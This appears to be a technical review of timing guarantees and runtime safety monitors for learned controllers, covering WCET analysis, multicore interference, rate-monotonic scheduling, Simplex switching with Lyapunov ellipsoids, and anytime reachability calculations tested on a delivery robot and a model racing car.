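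Hybrid analysis would avoid this mistake. Engineers time each block separately, then use the control-flow graph to combine the longest times along the slowest route. The result is 3,365 cycles, even though no test took that long. This estimate is still too low if a block never ran in its slowest conditions, for example with an empty cache. It can also be too high, because the slowest times of different blocks may never occur in the same run.

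Probabilistic analysis estimates how often a program will exceed a given time. The usual method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict rare floods. Engineers fit a curve to the slowest measurements and extend it to times longer than any they measured. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026), a paper on tracking people with radar, compares this method with a simple margin, which sets the time limit 5% above the 99.9th percentile of the measurements. Curves fitted to 10,000 measurements per configuration put the one-in-a-million time 0.4 to 1.3 ms above that limit, so the margin is too small for that level of confidence. The paper describes its guarantee as empirical, not as a proof.

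Even if a time limit is correctly set so that each check has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, a monitor that runs ten times a second would exceed it about once every 28 hours on average. For many machines that is too often, unless a late check leads to a safe fallback.

The curve is also valid only under certain conditions. The basic method treats each measurement as independent, but a slow run can leave the processor in a state that makes the next run slow too. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) reports 1,000 measurements per session of a program that aligns industrial inspection scans, but rejects the fitted curves as timing estimates because the measurements were correlated or the fit was poor. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) cites evidence that considering only one of the three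 standard families of curve can produce unsafe estimates. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) warns that probabilistic results depend on careful assumptions about the hardware and the conditions in which the program runs.

| Method | What the result means |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | No run takes longer, if the hardware model and loop limits are correct |
| Measurement of whole runs | The program can take at least this long |
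| Hybrid analysis | No run takes longer, if the tests caught every block at its slowest |
| Probabilistic analysis | Runs exceed the limit with a stated probability, if the statistical assumptions hold |

### Why several cores weaken a bound

Most high-performance processors have several cores, which can run different programs at the same time. The cores share memory and the connections to it. This can cause interference, where a program on one core slows down a program on another even if the two never exchange data.

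Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled the Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with four cores. Each core has a private 32 KB data cache, and all four share a second, 1 MB cache. As expected, they found interference in the shared cache, the main memory and the connection between them. They also found that a core's private cache is not fully protected, because anything in it must also be in the shared cache. When another core pushes an item out of the shared cache, the item may disappear from the private cache too.

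A bound for a program running alone can therefore be wrong when the other cores are busy. Static analysis may have shown that the example monitor's loop stays in the cache after the first pass. If another core pushed the loop out before every pass, and each miss again took 347 cycles, the misses would take 69,400 cycles instead of 3,470. Graphics processors pose similar problems for neural-network monitors.

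Khelassi and colleagues also trained a model to predict how much interference slows each part of a program. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 72% when training accounted for how often the code used the shared cache. Such a model can show engineers which code to change, but it is not accurate enough to provide a bound. The team also proposes configuring the operating system so that programs that slow each other down never run at the same time.

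Aviation authorities have written guidance on the problem. According to Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, developers following DO-178C, the general standard for airborne software, should consider how compiler settings, linker settings and hardware features affect the WCET, and should report their timing margins. For processors with several active cores, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the US Federal Aviation Administration followed with the closely matching *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Both apply when at least one program on the processor, or the hardware itself, is in the three most demanding of five assurance levels. Neither document is mandatory, but a developer who uses another method has to show that it meets the same regulations.

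The European guidance asks developers to identify every way in which the cores could interfere with each other and to check that their countermeasures work. Developers may determine a program's WCET separately if they show that they have dealt with timing interference for that program, or if the processor has robust partitioning, which means that no program can exceed its share of time or other resources, whatever the other cores are doing. Otherwise, they must determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by tests on the real processor with all its software running. EASA prefers such tests to simulation because the internal mechanisms that cause interference are usually proprietary.

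At the lowest of the three levels, developers may skip the interference analysis if the safety case does not require robust partitioning, but then they are not allowed to test programs separately. Neither document covers software that moves between cores during operation. They also leave out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once. The FAA explains that industry and regulators do not yet have enough experience with it.

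### From one program to a schedule

A monitor usually shares its processor with other programs, such as those that read sensors and drive motors. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, notes that one program's worst-case execution time (WCET) is therefore not enough to determine whether the whole system meets its deadlines. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* distinguishes the WCET from the worst-case response time, which also includes the time a program spends waiting for others.

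Real-time operating systems commonly give each repeating program, or task, a fixed priority. When a higher-priority task is ready, it interrupts any lower-priority one. In rate-monotonic scheduling, the tasks that repeat most often have the highest priority. In 1973, Liu and Layland proved that n such tasks always meet their deadlines if

C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

Here C is a task's WCET and T is its period, which is also its deadline. The left side is the utilisation, the share of processor time the tasks need. The limit is about 83% for two tasks and 78% for three, and it approaches 69% as the number of tasks grows. De Niza and colleagues use 69% because it is safe for any number of tasks.

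Suppose that two control tasks take 1 ms and 2 ms, and both run every 10 ms. A safety check takes 33 ms and runs every 50 ms. The utilisation is 10% + 20% + 66% = 96%, so the tasks fail the test. But a failed test does not mean that a task will be late, only that this particular proof does not apply. A more exact method calculates the response time R of the check from

R = C + Σ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉Cⱼ

C is the check's WCET, and the sum runs over the higher-priority tasks. The brackets round up, so ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is the most times task j can start before the check finishes. Because R is on both sides, engineers start with R = C and recalculate until R stops changing. Here the two control tasks together take 3 ms each time they run.

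| Round | 33 ms check | 36 ms check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 + 4 × 3 = 45 ms | 36 + 4 × 3 = 48 ms |
| 2 | 33 + 5 × 3 = 48 ms | 36 + 5 × 3 = 51 ms |
| 3 | 33 + 5 × 3 = 48 ms | 36 + 6 × 3 = 54 ms |
| 4 | | 36 + 6 × 3 = 54 ms |

The 33 ms check finishes after 48 ms and meets its deadline. The control tasks leave 7 ms free in every 10, so the check gets 28 ms of processor time in the first 40 ms. It then waits 3 ms while the control tasks run and completes its last 5 ms of work. The utilisation test is too strict here because 50 is a multiple of 10. When every period is a multiple of all the shorter ones, the tasks can use up to 100% of the processor without missing a deadline.

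The 36 ms check finishes after 54 ms and misses its deadline. Together, the tasks now need 51 ms of processor time every 50 ms, so if nothing stops the late checks, each one starts further behind schedule than the last.

This example also shows why a tight bound matters. If the check's true WCET is 33 ms but the analysis can only prove a bound of 36 ms, engineers have to reject a schedule that would have worked. That bound is only 9% above the true WCET, whereas the bound for matrix multiplication on the ESP32-C6 was 43% above the longest measured time.

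The latency budget has to include the response time of 48 ms, not the WCET of 33 ms. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 15 cm in the extra 15 ms. Giving the check the highest priority would cut its response time to 33 ms, but the control tasks would then miss their 10 ms deadlines.

The equation assumes that tasks never exceed their WCET, which the operating system can enforce with time budgets. It also assumes that tasks never wait for shared data. If a lower-priority logging task can spend up to 3 ms holding a lock on data the check needs, that time has to be added to the check's 33 ms. The check could then finish after 54 ms and miss its deadline.

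Such waits can be much longer than expected. In 1997, the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander kept restarting because a high-priority task was waiting for data that a low-priority task had locked. Medium-priority tasks kept interrupting the low-priority task before it could release the data. Engineers fixed the problem from Earth by switching on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives the task holding the lock the priority of the task waiting for it. Sha and Rajkumar had helped develop that method before their 1995 report on Simplex.

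### Monitors that are easy to bound

The drone monitor built by de Niza and colleagues expressed its safety rules as logical formulas and used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to test each command against them. Such a check is hard to bound because the solver searches for an answer, and the length of the search depends on the problem. The team sped up the checks by storing earlier results but never obtained a guaranteed WCET, so the drone needed a separate mechanism to issue a safe command when the solver ran late.

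A monitor is much easier to analyse if it has no recursion, every loop has a fixed limit and it reserves all its memory before it starts. A program that requests memory as it runs may have to search for free space, and the addresses it will receive and the contents of the cache are unknown at the time of analysis. Some reachability monitors still use a search but are designed to stop within a set time.

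Library routines can also do work that the analysis misses. The second microcontroller that Hölscher and colleagues tested, the MSP430, relies on software routines for some arithmetic that larger processors do in hardware. Their tool could not fully analyse these routines, so it marked the bounds for eight test programs as unsafe. Five of those programs did exceed their bounds. One took 945 million cycles, against a calculated bound of about 527,000.

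Some languages for writing monitors rule out most of these problems. NASA's Copilot and RTLola, from the German research centre CISPA, treat each sensor's readings as a stream of values over time. An engineer writes a rule for each output stream, such as "raise an alarm if the distance to the obstacle is less than the stopping distance". Copilot translates the rules into a C program that needs a constant amount of memory and does a bounded amount of work at each step. RTLola calculates before deployment how much memory a set of rules will need.

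A rule about the past needs a fixed amount of storage too. To compare the current speed with the speed three steps ago, a monitor only has to keep the last few values. An average over the past second is harder if readings arrive at irregular times, because the number of readings is unknown. If the average is needed ten times a second, RTLola can divide the second into ten parts and store only a running total and a count for each. Memory use then stays the same however many readings arrive.

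A monitor for the braking condition from the latency budget would be very short, because it only compares the distance to the hazard with v·t + v²/(2a). With whole-number arithmetic and the instruction timings that Hölscher and colleagues measured on the ESP32-C6, it would need about 6 cycles to load the distance and speed, 2 for the multiplications, 10 for the division, 1 for the addition and up to 4 for the final decision. The total is about 23 cycles, or 0.14 µs. A single cache miss would take 15 times as long, so keeping the monitor in memory that does not need a cache may be more useful than simplifying its formula.

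The software that runs the tasks must also be predictable. Ruiz's *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* describes restricted versions of the Ada programming language for safety-critical systems. Every task stays on one core with a fixed priority, and each core has its own queue of tasks. When tasks on different cores need the same data, they take turns in order of arrival. With n cores, a core waits for at most n − 1 others, so if each holds the data for at most 0.1 ms, the longest wait on a four-core processor is 0.3 ms. The central part of the supporting software has about 11,000 lines of Ada, and its single-core and multicore versions differ in only 15 places, so developers can reuse much of the evidence from earlier certification. These restrictions limit interference between tasks, but developers still have to account for interference inside the hardware.

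Designers who set fixed limits must also decide what happens when a limit is exceeded. For example, a monitor with room for 32 obstacles needs a rule for the 33rd. If the monitor ignores the extra obstacle, it may approve a path that hits it. If it encloses two nearby obstacles in one larger shape, it stays safe and keeps its time bound, but it will reject some paths that pass safely between them.

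## Switching on a safe region computed in advance

The braking monitor is short because a formula gives the stopping distance. Most machines have no such formula for their recoverable set. For example, whether a backup controller can return a robot to its path depends on the combination of how far the robot is to one side and which way it is pointing. In Simplex designs, engineers usually calculate in advance a region from which the backup can always recover, and store it in the monitor. At runtime, the monitor only has to test whether each predicted state lies inside that region.

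### The ellipsoid test

A common way to find such a region starts with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. It is zero at the state the backup aims for, positive everywhere else, and it falls for as long as the backup is in control. A machine that starts with a value of at most c therefore never exceeds c. If every state with a value of at most c is safe, the backup can recover from all of them. For a linear system, engineers can use the function xᵀPx, where x is the list of state variables and P is a grid of constants that they calculate from the system's equations. The states that satisfy

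xᵀPx ≤ c

form an ellipse if there are two variables and an ellipsoid if there are more.

Take a robot driving at 1 m/s beside a straight path, y metres to one side and pointing θ radians away from it. Suppose the backup turns the robot at a rate of −(y + 2θ) radians per second. For small angles, one suitable function is

V = 1.5y² + yθ + 0.5θ²

which falls at a rate of y² + θ² under this backup. The largest such ellipse that stays within 1 m of the path has c = 1. A robot 0.6 m from the path and pointing 0.3 rad away from it has V = 0.77, so it passes. If it points 0.8 rad away, V is 1.34 and the robot fails the test. If it points 0.8 rad back towards the path, V is only 0.38.

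With n state variables, the test takes at most n² + n multiplications, n² − 1 additions and one comparison. For four variables, that is 20 multiplications and 15 additions. The work is the same for every state, so the slowest run should take about as long as a typical one.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, timed such a test on a real pendulum that a small neural network balanced on a rotating arm. The system has four state variables, and calculating xᵀPx took between 0.17 and 0.38 µs in 10,000 samples. The monitor ran every 2 ms on its own processor core with a real-time operating system, while the network ran under Linux on other cores of the same chip. A round trip to the network took up to 3.98 ms of the 4 ms control period, so the learned controller was much closer to missing its deadline than the monitor was.

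### What an ellipsoid leaves out

The test rejects many states from which the backup would recover. In the example, a robot 0.9 m from the path and parallel to it has V = 1.22, so it fails the test, even though the backup would steer it back to the path without letting it move further away.

An ellipsoid can leave out part of the recoverable set, because it is symmetrical and has no dents, while the set can be lopsided or curve inwards. The share left out can also grow quickly with the number of variables. If the recoverable set were a rectangular box, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill 79% of the box with two variables, 31% with four and 8% with six. Engineers may be unable to use even that ellipsoid, because P also has to suit the backup controller.

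One remedy is to design the backup and its ellipsoid together. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, search offline for the combination with the largest ellipsoid inside a flat-sided safe region. They write the requirements as linear matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation software can solve.

Their method also sets a deadline for recovery, since a backup that keeps the machine safe may still take a long time to bring it back. They require V to fall by at least a fraction α in every control period. To bring the machine from a distance R to a distance r from its target state within k periods, the backup needs

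α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/k)

For example, if the distance has to shrink to a quarter within 0.5 s, V must fall by 24% per period when the backup runs every 50 ms, or by 43% when it runs every 100 ms. The formula treats V as proportional to the square of the distance, which is exact only when the ellipsoid is a sphere, so recovery can take longer when the ellipsoid is long and thin. If no controller can reduce V fast enough, the designers have to relax the deadline or change the control period.

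Doing more of the calculation at run time can recover some of the lost states. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, combined offline analysis with run-time reachability calculations. For an inverted pendulum with limited motor power, they report a usable region 227% larger than that of an earlier approach. Taken literally, that is more than three times as large, but the abstract of the journal version, *Real time reachability for verified simplex design*, gives "over twice as large".

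### When to switch and when to switch back

Testing only the current state can let a dangerous command through. Suppose the delivery robot has V = 0.77 and its learned controller turns it away from the path at 6.5 rad/s, its maximum rate. One 50 ms period later, V is 1.17 and the robot is outside the ellipse. A monitor that predicts the next state rejects the command before the robot leaves the ellipse.

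Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but their pendulum monitor omits it to save time and memory. They relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable set, so that a state just outside it would still be recoverable. To check this, they varied the parameters of a simulated pendulum by 5% and sampled states on the ellipsoid's boundary. The backup recovered from every sampled state, and the physical pendulum never failed because the prediction was missing. But neither result bounds how far a bad command could move the pendulum in one period.

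A monitor also doesn't need to predict the effect of each command if its stored region includes a margin for the worst one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The monitor switches to the backup when h < λ, where λ is the most that h could fall in one control period under any permitted commands. If h were a distance that could shrink by at most 1.5 m/s, a 50 ms period would give λ = 7.5 cm. The drawback is that the backup takes over near the edge even when the learned controller is steering away from it. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a Taylor expansion, a polynomial approximation of the barrier function, to derive another switching condition that takes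 little computation.

The stricter condition for returning control varies between designs. Mehmood and colleagues wait until h exceeds mλ for some m greater than 1. With m = 10 and λ = 7.5 cm, the learned controller gets control back at 75 cm, and the backup cannot be needed again before the tenth check. The pendulum monitor waits until xᵀPx falls below 0.1, an ellipsoid about a third as wide as the original. The earlier design for path-following robots in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed waiting time, called a dwell time.

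### Regions for different bends

In their 2026 design for the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues store a separate safe region for each narrow range of path curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. One range runs from 0.85 to 0.95 per metre, or bends with a radius of about 1.1 m. A single region would have to be safe on every bend. It would be small because sharp left and sharp right bends endanger the robot in different states.

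The offline calculation has two stages. The first finds a small ellipse inside which the backup brings the robot back on any bend in the design range. The software generates ten candidates for P and, for each, searches for the largest c it can verify. To verify c, it shows that any two neighbouring trajectories inside the ellipse draw closer together, a property called contraction. It calculates with ranges of values instead of single numbers, so one calculation covers every state in a box. If the ranges are too wide to show whether contraction holds, it splits the box and repeats the calculation.

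The second stage extends the region beyond the ellipse. For each range of curvature, the software starts with one cell that covers all states. It calculates an enclosure that contains every trajectory from that cell over 3.5 s under the backup. It accepts the cell if the whole enclosure stays within 1 m of the path and at some moment lies entirely inside the ellipse. Otherwise it splits the cell and tests the parts. After ten rounds of splitting, it discards any cell that still fails, even if the backup could recover from some of the states in it. The accepted cells can form a lopsided or dented region. The software also records the longest time any accepted cell takes to reach the ellipse.

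The team compared 24 settings of the backup controller and kept two. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. Analysing one setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so all 24 would take about 40 hours at that rate, but none of this time counts towards the latency budget.

During operation, the monitor estimates the range of curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery and finds every stored range that overlaps it. A state passes only if it lies in the intersection of the safe regions computed for those stored ranges. If each stored range is 0.1 per metre wide, a path whose curvature varies from 0.42 to 0.58 per metre can overlap three of them. A steady bend overlaps fewer ranges, which leaves a larger intersection and gives the learned controller more freedom than it would have if the monitor always allowed for every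 bend.

Jäger and colleagues treat the intersection as a guarantee even when the curvature changes during a recovery, but their proof for each cell assumes that the curvature stays within one range. A robot could start inside the regions for two ranges, move while the curvature is in the first range, and leave the region for the second before the curvature changes. No violations occurred in simulations that included changing curvature, but a complete proof would have to show that the robot stays in the intersection.

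### Choosing between two backups

In each cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would produce and checks whether it lies in either backup's safe region, starting with the backup that has the shorter maximum recovery time. The first backup whose region contains the predicted state becomes the designated one, and the robot carries out the command. If neither region contains it, the robot rejects the command and the backup designated in the previous cycle takes over. If the previous cycle's prediction was accurate, this backup can still recover, because the monitor has already checked that the current state is in the backup's region.

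While a backup is in control, the monitor allows a change to a faster backup only if the change is safe and the robot is heading towards the path. Each change must be to a faster backup, which limits the number of changes in a recovery. The learned controller regains control when the robot is inside the first-stage ellipse, with xᵀPx ≤ αc. Here α is a safety factor, unrelated to the decay rate in Adhikary and Dey's formula. In simulation, setting α to 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 made no consistent difference.

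In simulated runs with a steering fault, having both backups let the learned controller go slightly further from the path before the monitor intervened. The robot was on average 0.44 m from the path when a backup took over, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower backup and 0.39 m with only the faster one. Recovery took 2.5 s on average with both backups, 2.8 s with only the slower one and 2.3 s with only the faster one.

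### An observed maximum, not a bound

The delivery robot's mean of 0.028 ms and maximum of 4.13 ms come from 81,749 decisions on circular test tracks. The maximum is more than 100 standard deviations above the mean, and Jäger and colleagues did not establish the cause. Another program may have interrupted the check, or the processor may have had to fetch data from main memory.

Without knowing the cause, engineers cannot tell whether 4.13 ms is close to the WCET. The decisions cover about 68 minutes of driving, while a robot working an eight-hour day makes 576,000. A circular track may also be an easy test, because its curvature is nearly constant and the monitor has few regions to combine. A winding path could require more work in each check.

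Much of the program should be suitable for static analysis. It has only two backups, a fixed set of curvature ranges, and at most 61 waypoints in each curvature estimate, which limits how many times its loops can run. The hardware is a greater obstacle because the robot's Intel Core i7 is a complex multicore processor. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing and schedulability analysis. A WCET ten times the observed maximum would still fit within the 50 ms period, but it would leave only about 9 ms for everything else.

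### On time but wrong

A one-period prediction was enough in the idealised simulation, which used the same equations as the offline calculation. Even there, the largest deviation was 0.98 m. The team then tried longer horizons in a simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the physical robot. The next table gives the largest deviations on circular tracks with injected faults. In simulation, the circle had a gentle bend and the robot had one backup at a time. The physical tests also included sharper bends and both backups together.

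| Prediction horizon | Largest deviation, simulation with slip | Largest deviation, physical robot | Physical interventions | Physical violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (50 ms) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 periods (250 ms) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 periods (500 ms) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 periods (750 ms) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

These violations happened because the monitor's model was wrong, not because its checks were late. The slowest check took 4.13 ms, in which a robot moving at 1 m/s covers about 4 mm, and finished with more than 45 ms of its period left. In the model, the robot takes up a new speed and turning rate immediately and its wheels never slip. The physical robot needs time to respond, so it can already be outside the recoverable set when the model places it inside. A faster processor would not have prevented these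 violations, although a monitor with a more accurate model would still have to meet its deadlines.

The longer horizon makes the monitor intervene earlier, which compensates for some of the model's errors, but the team chose the horizon's length by experiment. If the 70 interventions were independent, zero violations would still be consistent with a true violation rate of about 4%, at 95% confidence. A longer horizon also weakens the reasoning behind the designated backup, because the published rule tests only the state at the end of the prediction, now 750 ms away, and not the state the robot will be in at the next cycle.

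All three violations with the ten-period horizon occurred when the robot had two backups. Jäger and colleagues trace them to direct switches to the faster backup during a recovery. The second backup gave the learned controller more freedom in the idealised simulation, but on the physical robot it also added another decision that depended on the inaccurate model.

A more principled correction, which the team proposes, would include wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the offline calculation. That could require more state variables and far more cells. If each split halves a cell, ten rounds of splitting divide a two-variable space into at most 1,024 cells, or 32 by 32. The same resolution with four variables would require more than a million cells.

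Finally, the team tested the monitor with the behaviour-cloned network on an urban track. They set the horizon to twelve periods, a value they had not tried on the circular tracks. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m from its path. The backups took over at the start and end of the track, which the team attributed to breaks in the path data. Otherwise, they took over three times in total, all at the last sharp bend, for at most 1.05 s at a time. The team reports no runs without the monitor, so it is unclear whether the network would have crossed the 1 m limit there on its own.

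## Predicting reachable states within a fixed time budget

A monitor can avoid some of the conservatism of a stored region by calculating the reachable set during operation. It then has to prove safety only for the machine's current state and the current obstacles. But the whole calculation counts towards the latency budget.

Calculating the exact reachable set is usually impossible. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites a 1995 result that no algorithm can calculate this set for general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. Monitors therefore calculate an enclosure, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If the enclosure contains no hazardous state, the machine cannot reach one within the prediction horizon.

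### Enclosing the future in boxes

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each state variable a lowest and a highest value. The first box covers the machine's current state, including any sensor error. It should also allow for the distance the machine travels while the monitor calculates.

The monitor divides the horizon into steps. For each step, it finds the fastest rate at which each variable could rise or fall anywhere in or near the current box, and moves the sides of the box by that rate times the length of the step. It then checks whether the space swept out during the step overlaps a box drawn around a hazard. This check covers every moment of the step, so it cannot miss a narrow post, as testing only separate points along the path could.

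Suppose a robot driving at 1 m/s starts turning left at 1 rad/s, and a wall runs parallel to its original direction, 0.55 m to its left. After one second, the robot will be 0.46 m further left, so the turn is safe. Its sideways speed in m/s is the sine of its heading angle, which grows from 0 to 1 rad. A monitor that treats the whole second as one step must use the highest sideways speed, 0.84 m/s, throughout, so its box extends 0.84 m to the left, past the wall. With two steps, the monitor can use a limit of 0.48 m/s for the first half-second.

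| Number of steps | Length of each step | Furthest left the box extends | Overlaps the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 0.84 m | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.66 m | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 s | 0.56 m | Yes |
| 8 | 0.125 s | 0.51 m | No |

Each time the number of steps doubles, the error roughly halves, but the calculation takes about twice as long.

Boxes also add error because they cannot tilt. If the possible states form a square tilted by 45°, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. The next step starts from the whole box, including corners that the machine cannot reach. If the set keeps turning and the monitor draws a new box every 45°, the box is four times its original width after half a turn, although the true set has not grown. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Shorter steps do not remove it, because the monitor draws a new box after each one.

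Other shapes, such as zonotopes and Taylor models, fit the reachable set more closely. A zonotope has matching opposite sides and can tilt and stretch, while a Taylor model combines a curved shape with a margin for error. Jäger and colleagues note that accurate methods for machines with nonlinear motion usually take too long to run during operation. They used Taylor models for the delivery robot, but only in the offline calculation.

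### Refining the answer while time remains

Bak and colleagues made the box calculation fit a time limit by turning it into an anytime algorithm, which produces a usable result early and improves it until time runs out. The first pass covers the whole horizon in a few long steps. If time remains, the algorithm halves the step length and repeats the calculation.

Suppose each step in the wall example takes 1 ms to calculate. The first three passes take 1, 2 and 4 ms, and each predicts a set of reachable states that overlaps the wall. With a budget of 10 ms, there is no time for the fourth pass, which takes 8 ms, so the monitor rejects a safe turn. With a budget of 25 ms, all four passes finish in a total of 15 ms, and the monitor accepts the turn.

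Stopping early cannot make the monitor miss a hazard, because every completed pass encloses all the states that the machine could reach. A coarse pass also includes states that the machine could not reach, so stopping early can cause a false alarm. If any completed pass contains no hazardous states, the machine is safe for the whole horizon.

This holds only for completed passes. If the monitor stopped the fourth pass after five of its eight steps, it would have checked only 0.625 s of the turn and could miss a hazard in the rest. It would have to discard that pass and use the result of the third. The enclosure also depends on an accurate model of the machine, so it would not have prevented the delivery robot's violations unless the model had allowed for wheel slip and slow actuators.

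Bak and colleagues used this calculation to extend a stored region and more than double the usable region of their inverted pendulum. If a one-step prediction leaves the stored region, the monitor calculates whether the machine is still recoverable. Jäger and colleagues call such designs "proofs-on-demand". In their 2016 journal article, Bak and colleagues also ran the algorithm on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are small, inexpensive chips. They describe this as the first real-time reachability calculation for a hybrid system on embedded hardware.

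### A test on a model racing car

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, adapted the algorithm to a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car's control period is 50 ms, of which the monitor normally has 25 ms to predict reachable states over the next second. The first pass uses ten steps of 0.1 s, and each later pass halves the step size, so a fifth pass would have 160 steps of 6.25 ms.

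The monitor assumes that the car's current command stays the same for the whole second and that other cars keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes overlap a wall, a traffic cone or the predicted boxes of another car, the backup controller takes over. The original controller regains control only after its commands have been safe for 30 control periods, or 1.5 s.

The team based the one-second horizon on how long the car takes to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. A car that brakes evenly to a halt in one second covers half the distance it would have covered at constant speed. At 1.5 m/s, it therefore needs 0.75 m to stop, so a clear path of 1.5 m leaves another 0.75 m, or half a second of travel, for delays.

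The monitor estimates that each new pass will take twice as long as the last one, adds a margin, and starts the pass only if the total fits in the remaining time. The estimate can be wrong, partly because the team used ordinary Linux instead of a real-time operating system, so other programs could delay a check. A pass also stops as soon as it finds an overlap, so its running time doesn't reliably predict how long a finer pass will take if that pass finds no overlap. The team chose to run as many passes as possible and accepted that some checks would be late.

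The next table gives the results for the laptop the team used for simulations and for the small Jetson TX2 computer on the car.

| Computer | Car's speed | Time budget | Mean time | Maximum observed time | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 7.00 ms | 10.71 ms | 0.13% |
| Laptop | 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 15.42 ms | 28.49 ms | 2.62% |
| Laptop | 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 6.85 ms | 11.10 ms | 0.27% |
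| Laptop | 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 14.86 ms | 28.36 ms | 2.83% |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 5.07 ms | 10.87 ms | 0.58% |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 10.41 ms | 24.42 ms | 0.00% |
| Jetson TX2 | 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 5.56 ms | 14.36 ms | 1.61% |
| Jetson TX2 | 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 9.36 ms | 31.60 ms | 0.03% |

A missed deadline here means that a check overran its time budget. The budget left at least 25 ms of the control period, so a slightly late result could still arrive before the period ended. At 20 checks a second, a miss rate of 2.83% means about one late check every 1.8 s.

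Each maximum time is an average of the slowest checks from repeated runs, so some checks took longer than the table shows. In the last row, the slowest check's time had a standard deviation of 17.81 ms across runs, which suggests that at least one check took longer than the 50 ms period. Musau and colleagues do not present any of these figures as a WCET, because the Robot Operating System, the software framework that connects the car's programs, makes a WCET extremely hard to establish.

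The Jetson's averages were low partly because most of the real track was less than 1 m wide and the boxes often hit a wall early, which ended the pass. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, an earlier paper on the same car, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues report that four learned controllers drove the real car for only 9% to 26% of the time on average, and the backup drove for the rest. The car had no collisions in 80 runs.

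### Why collisions remained

In the earlier paper, which had traffic cones but no other cars, the simulated car collided in 93 of 1,440 runs. The later paper added other cars and compared three controllers with and without the monitor. One followed a fixed path, another steered towards the widest gap, and the third was a neural network that steered from camera images. The totals below combine all speeds and obstacle settings, with 60 one-minute runs in each cell.

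| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 | 0 |
| Gap follower | 6 | 10 |
| Vision network | 41 | 12 |

The monitor prevented all of the path follower's collisions and most of the vision network's. Of the network's 12 remaining collisions, 11 happened at 1.0 m/s or faster.

The backup controller is one likely reason. It was a slower version of the gap follower, limited to 0.3 m/s, which stopped if an obstacle came within 0.5 m. Musau and colleagues had not verified it, because they aimed to test the switching. Their monitor also checks whether the current command would cause a collision, not whether the backup could avoid one after taking over, so the car may already have left the recoverable set when the monitor switches.

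The gap follower did worse with the monitor because of a single speed setting. At 0.5 m/s, in the races with fewer cars, it collided in all ten runs with the monitor and in none without it. The backup's low speed may have contributed, since the other cars were travelling at 0.5 m/s and could have hit a car that had slowed or stopped. At higher speeds, the monitor eliminated the gap follower's collisions.

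In later experiments, the team removed all the remaining collisions by making the horizon much longer, but the backup then drove far more of the time. A longer horizon makes the monitor intervene earlier, as with the delivery robot, and here it also gives the boxes more time to grow.

Uncertainty makes the boxes grow even faster. With the car's exact position and no allowance for model error, the vision network drove 80% of the time. This fell to 63% with a 20% allowance for error in the model's parameters, and to 38% with a 45% allowance. When the position was estimated from sensor data, increasing the allowance from zero to 45% enlarged the total area of the boxes about 240-fold. The network's share of driving fell from 77% to under 2%, with the backup controlling the car the rest of the time.

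### Predicting a learned controller's later commands

The model car's monitor assumes that one command stays in force for a second, but the controller issues 20 commands in that time. This assumption causes false alarms because a car entering a bend may be heading for a wall that its next few commands would steer it away from.

*Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes RusTReach, a program designed to predict those later commands. RusTReach calculates boxes with the same anytime method but runs the neural network at each step to get a new command. The researchers tested it on a simulated quadcopter, with the calculations running on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer.

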